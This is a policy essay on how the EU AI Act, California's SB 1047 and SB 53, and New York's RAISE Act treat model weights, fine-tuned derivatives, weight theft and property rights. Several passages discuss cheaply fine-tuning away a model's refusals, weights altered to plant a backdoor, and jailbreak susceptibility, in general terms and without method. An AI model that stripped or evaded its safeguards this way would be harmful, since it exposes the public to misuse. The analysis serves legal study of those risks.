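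Even the more optimistic figures may not mean much protection. *Open Technical Problems* notes that thousands of fine-tuning steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A safeguard that lasts that long will stop a casual user, but hardly anyone trying to build a weapon.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this as a way to build safeguards that resist tampering. It might work better than training a model to refuse, because a model that refuses a question may still contain the answer, and an attacker then only has to change how it responds. When the model has never learned the answer, the attacker has to train it on the missing material.

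OpenAI's results were less encouraging. The company roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without that reduction. The two findings may not conflict, since a model can still learn most of a dataset's contents from half of it. Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information, and OpenAI has found that web browsing substantially improves a model's biology results.

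### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, broadly whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under their own name. The Act says that people may fine-tune models "into new models", but it doesn't specify when someone who does this becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose an answer. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

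The answer depends first on who makes the change. The Commission treats a model as the same model whatever its original provider does to it after the main training run begins, including fine-tuning, rounding its weights or extensive further training, before or after release. It chose this broad definition because developers work in so many overlapping stages that it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

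Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modifier used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

If the modifier doesn't know how much computation that was and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it isn't. The Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities at 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose at 10²³.

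Someone who crosses the threshold with an ordinary model has fairly light duties. They have to document the change, have a copyright policy for the data they added and publish a summary of that data. A modifier outside the EU also has to appoint a representative there. (Some of these duties fall away for open-source models.)

The duties are much heavier if the original is a model with systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the altered version is one too. The modifier has to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

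The Commission set the threshold as a fraction to treat large and small models alike, since the same extra training takes more computation on a larger model. It also reasoned that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. It accepted that few modifications would meet the test in 2025 and called the rule mainly forward-looking.

### Eight trillion tokens and ten million

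The arithmetic shows how large a modification has to be. The Commission estimates the training compute of a typical language model with the same formula as the American export rule, 6 × weights × tokens. Take a model with 70 billion weights whose developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens:

| Training | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24 trillion | About 10²⁵ |
| One third of that | 8 trillion | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
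| Fine-tuning by someone else | 10 million | About 4 × 10¹⁸ |

The fine-tuning run would have to be about 800,000 times larger to reach the threshold. Because the number of weights doesn't change, a modifier crosses the threshold only by training the model on more than a third as much text as the original developer used. Few people who want to remove a model's refusals need to train it that much.

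The Commission also allows providers' estimates of training compute to be off by up to 30%. For a model of this size, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 700,000 times as many as the fine-tuning run used.

California legislators had noticed the problem by June 2024, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) cited OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The comparison shows that the amount of training is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. It doesn't show that 200,000 tokens are enough to remove safeguards, because a change in behaviour needn't be a dangerous one.

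### Four ways to recognise a new model

The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a small modification had made a significant difference. Someone who removes a powerful model's refusals and publishes the result has arguably increased its systemic risk, regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning used.

Another part of the guidelines, however, implies that removing safeguards creates no new systemic risk. A provider can't escape the rules for models with systemic risk by showing that its safeguards work, because the Commission regards the risk as present even when safeguards reduce it. By that reasoning, the original provider was already responsible for a dangerous model and should have considered what would happen without the safeguards.

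The two arguments rely on different ideas of what makes a model new. Legislators could judge this by the computation used, the change in behaviour, the intended purpose or what the original developer could foresee. The table applies each test to three modifications by an outsider.

| Test | Removing refusals with 10 million tokens | Turning a picture model into a mushroom guide | Training on 8 trillion more tokens of general text |
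|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Same model | Same model | At the threshold for a new model |
| Behaviour | New model | New model, if the test includes mushrooms | Depends on the results |
| Intended purpose | Probably the same model | New model | Same model |
| Foresight | Original developer remains responsible | Depends on whether it expected such uses | Modifier becomes responsible |

Computation is the easiest criterion to check, because a company can work it out from its own records before it starts fine-tuning. A start-up that fine-tunes a model for customer service can be confident that it won't acquire a provider's duties by accident. The American export rule also used a compute test for derived models. But a compute test gives the wrong answer for the first modification, the most dangerous of the three.

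The Commission also doesn't explain how to count successive changes by different people. If three companies in turn each add a fifth of the original training computation, the total rises by 60%, but none of them crosses the threshold alone.

A test of behaviour would catch the missing refusals, since anyone could ask both versions the same harmful questions and compare the answers. But harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, so a small company might become a provider without intending to or noticing. Regulators would have to say how large a change counts and how to test for it. Tests can also miss hidden behaviour, as research on backdoors shows.

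Purpose is a good test of whether a modified product is still the same product when the product is specialised. The Commission quotes general EU product guidance under which a product may count as new after important changes to its "original performance, purpose or type", and under the product liability directive it also matters whether a change was foreseen. But a chatbot stripped of its refusals may still have the same stated purpose, to answer questions.

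The foresight test makes the original developer responsible for changes it could have expected. Removing refusals is about as predictable as misuse gets. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. But the developer can't recall the weights after release, so a duty to control later versions would be pointless. A duty on the developer can only be useful before release, when it can still test an altered version, as OpenAI did, and decide not to publish the weights.

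Under the foresight test alone, however, a person who deliberately removes the safeguards escapes responsibility. The law could combine the two tests by requiring the original developer to assess predictable changes before release and holding anyone who publishes a version without safeguards responsible for doing so. The behaviour test would then apply only to people who meant to change the behaviour, so it would not cover the customer service start-up.

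### The dispute over derivatives in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have left the first developer responsible for most altered versions of a model. It applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computation to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither these models nor their "derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Their tests would have had to address changes others might make, including the removal of safeguards.

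Under the bill, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. That number of operations is 30% of the general threshold, close to the fraction the Commission later chose. The attacker OpenAI imagined, with a budget of several million dollars, would have fallen short of the cost threshold and had no duties. The company that published the weights would have had to plan for the attack.

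Earlier drafts had been stricter. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, one version counted a model's hazardous capabilities even if they would appear only after fine-tuning. The Assembly committee otherwise supported the bill but wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee a model's safety after so much additional training by other people.

Critics thought it unfair to blame the first developer for what others did. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in a 2024 commentary for Fortune that developers can't predict every possible use of a model and would become defensive. Representative Zoe Lofgren predicted that developers would "stop releasing open-source models", according to Reason. Wu reports in *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* that opponents also feared companies like Meta would close their models, leaving start-ups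 that couldn't afford to train their own with nothing to build on.

Li's argument is strong for uses that nobody could have imagined, but weak for the removal of refusals. Lofgren's is harder to answer, because if no known method makes safeguards last, a developer whose model would be dangerous without them can comply only by keeping the weights private. Supporters of the bill could reply that a model that dangerous shouldn't be public, but they would have to accept that start-ups and researchers would lose access to it too.

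The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, complained that the bill set no threshold for some derivatives, so anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The firm seems to have misread the bill. The definition of a derivative determined which altered copies the original developer had to consider. Someone who made a small change didn't become a developer and had no duties under the bill.

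The case for SB 1047 rested partly on who could prevent the harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* for keeping the first developer responsible because safeguards can be trivial to undo. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, similarly argued that it would encourage developers to reduce risks at the source without unduly burdening people who build on open models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

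Amendments in August 2024 met some of the objections. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. They would be liable only if their model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. If an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer wouldn't be liable.

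This resembles OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss added little to what other open-weight models could already do. The argument is reasonable for one release but weaker when every developer uses it. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, after ten releases the public may have a model that nobody would have published in one step.

The amendments also seem to have introduced a drafting error. Read literally, the final definition of a fine-tuned derivative covers only versions that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, which leaves out the cheap changes that worried the bill's supporters. Calvin described the $10 million threshold as a protection for people who fine-tune models, so the legislature probably didn't mean to excuse the original developer. The developer would still have had to test for the removal of safeguards, but a court might have had to decide whether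 its other duties extended to a version someone had altered for a few hundred dollars.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the bill's size threshold, writing that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. The bill's rules on fine-tuning applied only to models derived from a covered model, so someone who fine-tuned a model that had cost $90 million to train could have removed every safeguard without creating duties for anyone.

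## Laws and proposals that give models their own category

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, which defines "model weight." In most of the earlier cases, officials and judges had to fit weights into categories written for other things. SB 53 and a few similar laws contain rules written specifically for models, so they can set duties without classifying weights as software or data.

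### How the laws define models and weights

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, defined a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model" that helps determine its outputs. It directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report who owned and held the weights and how the weights were protected. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the think tank CSIS, the order nonetheless inspired the high compute thresholds in many state bills.

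SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines model weights similarly but adds that training must have adjusted the parameter. Read literally, this excludes numbers that a person or model writes directly, like those in the Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra produced in a single reply. The gap doesn't matter yet, because SB 53 covers only models too large for anyone to write this way.

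Neither definition settles whether a numerical parameter is software or data. SB 53 comes closest when it defines deploying a model as making it available for purposes including "combination with other software". The word "other" implies that a model is software too, but no duty in the Act depends on this.

The definitions of "model" are less consistent. The EU's AI Act describes a general-purpose AI model as an AI model that can competently do many different tasks, but never defines "AI model" itself. Recital 97 adds that a model is a component of an AI system and needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. California defines an AI model as a "machine-based system" that varies in autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is very close to the EU's definition of an AI system.

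People often confuse AI models with AI systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents. It found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models, many of which described a model only by its relation to a system.

| | Which models | Who has duties | What it requires for weights | Status |
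|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer | Report who owns and holds them, and how they are protected | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; heavier duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Whoever places the model on the EU market | Adequate cybersecurity, if the model has systemic risk | Model duties began in August 2025 |
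| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | The developer, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish security practices for unreleased weights; report theft or tampering that causes death or injury | In effect since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same, with faster reporting | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Stolen and altered weights

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or removal, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copies a frontier model's weights from a developer in San Francisco, the developer therefore doesn't have to report the theft. If the spy's employer later uses the model in a cyberattack on a hospital and a patient dies, the developer has 15 days after discovering the incident to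 tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority.

The same applies to altered weights. If an employee planted a backdoor in a frontier model by changing its weights without authorisation, this rule wouldn't require a report until the backdoor hurt someone.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the limit to actual harm among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. New York made a similar change to its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The original bill, published by the New York State Senate, counted theft, accidental release or "escape" of the weights as a safety incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended version uses California's definition.

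The original New York wording required evidence of increased risk, so it already left out cases that developers could reasonably object to reporting, such as an employee opening the wrong folder. Under the narrower rule, the government may learn of a theft only after the thief has used the model. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for models with systemic risk is stricter. Developers who follow it are expected to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

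SB 53's duty to protect weights is also modest. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it secures unreleased weights, and then follow it. The committee notes that the bill sets no particular standard for that security. A developer that doesn't follow its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, so promising less lowers the risk. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, set specific requirements, including a ban on windows in server rooms.

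### Duties that depend on the developer, the release or the risk

Most of these duties apply to the developer rather than the file. A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year only has to publish a short report on each model and report incidents. A cloud company that stores a copy of someone else's weights has no duties under SB 53 for that copy. Neither does a person who removes the refusals from a published model, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, the required amount of computation.

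Some duties begin with deployment. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish its report on a model by the time it makes the model available to others. This covers both downloads and hosted access, so California avoids the question Commerce faced over Fable, whether a model has been transferred when a customer uses it. The AI Act also applies regardless of how a provider supplies its model. But SB 53 also requires large developers to assess the risks of using a model internally, whereas recital 97 of the AI Act exempts some purely internal uses.

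Capability mostly determines which risks developers must look for, rather than which developers the law covers. Large developers must assess whether a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon. But a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is exempt from this duty, however dangerous it is. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which were below the threshold in 2025 although American government tests found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

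The EU can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, as CSIS notes. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

#### New York's ownership register

The RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose who owns them. Under the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". This assumes that someone can own a model, but courts haven't settled what rights the owner of a published model would have.

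Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and CSIS says the law requires independent evaluation. Congress could override all three state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

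### A property right made for weights

None of these laws gives developers rights over their models' weights. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* describes this gap as a mismatch with the weights' commercial importance. A sui generis right, created specifically for weights, would let a developer sue a stranger who copied a leaked or re-uploaded file.

#### Chip layouts

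American chipmakers had a similar problem in the early 1980s. A rival could photograph the layers of a chip and reproduce its layout for a small fraction of the design cost. Copyright protection was doubtful because layouts are functional, and most weren't inventive enough for a patent. In the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, Congress created a ten-year right for layouts. Owners had to register a layout within two years of first selling the chip. The Act let competitors copy a layout to study it and use what they learned in their own original layouts.

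Chipmakers have rarely gone to court over the right. The two best-known cases are *Brooktree v. Advanced Micro Devices*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1992, and *Altera v. Clear Logic*, from 2005. The owner of the layout won both. Lawsuits may be rare because the Act deterred copying, or because copying became impractical as chips grew more complex and their layouts became tied to a particular factory's methods.

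The second explanation wouldn't apply to weights, since a large weight file is about as easy to copy as a small one. That makes the case for a special right somewhat stronger than the history of the chip law suggests. But legislators would have to decide whether to allow distillation, in which competitors train on a model's answers. It is the closest equivalent to studying a rival's chip layout. Allowing it would leave out the copying that American developers complain about most, while banning it would go much further than the chip law did and could protect leading developers from competition.

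#### Databases

The European Union created its database right in 1996 to encourage investment. In 2005 the European Commission found that the right's economic impact was unproven. The number of European databases in a leading industry directory had risen to more than 4,000 in 2001, then fallen to about 3,100 in 2004, roughly the same as in 1998. The Commission considered abolishing the right but left it in place. In its second evaluation, in 2018, it again found no proven effect on the production of databases or the industry's competitiveness.

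Publishers have used the database right in court, including in the cases about horse races and football fixtures, far more than chipmakers have used theirs. These lawsuits show that the right is useful to its owners, but they don't show that it leads anyone to make more databases. A directory count is also weak evidence, because nobody knows how many databases companies would have made without the right. Still, two evaluations more than a decade apart failed to find the benefit used to justify it.

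The database right also shows how hard it is to withdraw a property right once companies rely on it. Instead of repealing the right, the EU narrowed it in the Data Act of 2023, so that it no longer covers databases of data generated by connected products, such as readings from a car or a wind turbine.

The strongest objection to a property right in weights is that developers already train very expensive models without one, and can keep the weights secret by hosting the models instead of releasing them. The right would mainly help developers that publish their weights or put them in an app, and many of those that publish weights want people to copy them. Legislators would need evidence that companies are holding back useful models because they can't stop copying.

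#### Object code

Programmers might have received a special right too. In 1978 the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, published model rules for one. Congress chose copyright instead and added a definition of computer programs to the Copyright Act in 1980. The judges in *Apple v. Franklin* could therefore apply an existing law with established remedies when they extended protection to object code in 1983. Copyright treaties also helped owners abroad, whereas the chip law protected foreign layouts mainly if their makers' countries offered American companies similar protection.

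Unlike object code, weights usually have no human author. Legislators could waive the need for one, but they would be creating a special right and calling it copyright. That right would also last far too long, because American copyright in employees' work generally lasts 95 years from publication and a leading model can be out of date within a year.

### Weights as a regulated asset

A government worried about theft could put duties on everyone who holds dangerous weights without changing the law on who owns them. American laboratories that keep certain pathogens must already register with the government, control who has access and report any theft or loss, even if nobody falls ill. A similar status for weights would close two gaps in SB 53 by covering the cloud company that stores a copy and requiring a report as soon as anyone discovered a theft. Executive Order 14110 was a small step in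 this direction, since it called for reports on who possessed the weights as well as who had developed them.

Under Recital 115 of the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk should consider leaks, unauthorised releases and theft. The recital lists securing the weights as one way to protect a model. It applies only to providers, so a company that merely stores the weights for a provider is not covered.

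The main difficulty is publication, because a regulator can inspect a few dozen data centres but can't register everyone who has downloaded a file. The status would therefore have to end at publication, as SB 53's security duty does, or come with a ban on publishing the most dangerous models. In the United States, such a ban would raise the free speech questions that Commerce avoided. The regulator would also have trouble recognising the asset from the file alone, as a customs officer would under the AI Diffusion Rule. Holders would need a record of each model's origin, which a thief wouldn't pass on.

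This status makes most sense for a few closed models whose theft would do serious damage. Their developers already have commercial reasons to protect the weights, so the law would add most by setting a minimum security standard and requiring prompt reports of theft.

### Rules for each component

Nobel and colleagues divide AI into eight parts, including computing power, training data, source code, weights and system prompts (standing instructions that a company adds to each user's request). A developer can share any of these fully, partly or not at all, so Nobel and colleagues object to treating a model as simply open or closed and want laws to take account of the differences.

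In their best example, a developer that publishes dangerous weights "as is" can argue that it no longer controls what people do with them, while one that publishes its safety tests gives injured people evidence to use against it. Liability law may therefore discourage developers from publishing safety tests, which is the more useful kind of openness. Separate rules for each component could narrow the defences of developers that release weights "as is" and protect those that disclose their tests.

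Nobel and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that the components depend on each other. Publishing weights does little for competition if only a few companies have the chips to run them, and a rule for one component can change what developers do with the rest. The same problem arises when someone is hurt. If a filter would have stopped the mushroom app from recommending a death cap, a claimant can blame the weights for the mistake or the app for lacking a filter, and separate rules wouldn't settle how to divide the responsibility.

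Courts can sometimes divide responsibility for a model's output without new rules. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of an app called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers and not the underlying model, because it found that parts they had added had led the model to produce the material.

The proposal is a research agenda and doesn't include finished rules. It would probably be most useful for drafting laws. For example, a legislature that wanted to encourage outside safety research could ask which components researchers need, and might find that test results or supervised access to the weights would be enough.

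### Letting each law choose its own label

The main alternative to a new category is to let each body of law classify weights for its own purpose. A letter, for example, can already be a copyrighted work, personal data, a trade secret and evidence in a trial, without the law needing a single category for letters. A judge deciding whether weights contain a song needs different facts from one deciding whether they caused a poisoning.

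This approach has drawbacks. A company has to pay for separate legal advice on the same file, which is harder for a start-up than for Google. The company can also describe the file differently to different authorities. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from billions of photographs, told regulators that its algorithm was separate from its database of face embeddings. Sun and colleagues use the dispute to illustrate how unclear definitions can matter, though they attribute the different outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law.

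Laws are most confusing when they use the same word for different things, as the EU's AI Act and California law do with "model". If a developer changes the filter around a chatbot but leaves the weights alone, it has changed the system, not the model, under the AI Act. California's definition of a model resembles the EU's definition of a system, so it is less clear there whether the developer has "substantially modified" the model and must publish a new report.

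Legislators could fix this without creating a new legal category. Sun and colleagues propose using "model" for only the weights and architecture, and "system" for a model combined with other components, including an interface. If every law used these definitions, a court could still decide that a model was a product for one purpose and personal data for another, but it would be clear which object the court meant. SB 53 already requires the Department of Technology to consider international standards when it recommends new definitions, and to follow federal definitions where they suit the Act's purposes.

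A single federal law would remove many of the differences between states, but not those between fields of law. Even if Congress replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act with one definition of a frontier model, a judge in a copyright case would still have to decide whether the weights contained a copy of someone's book.
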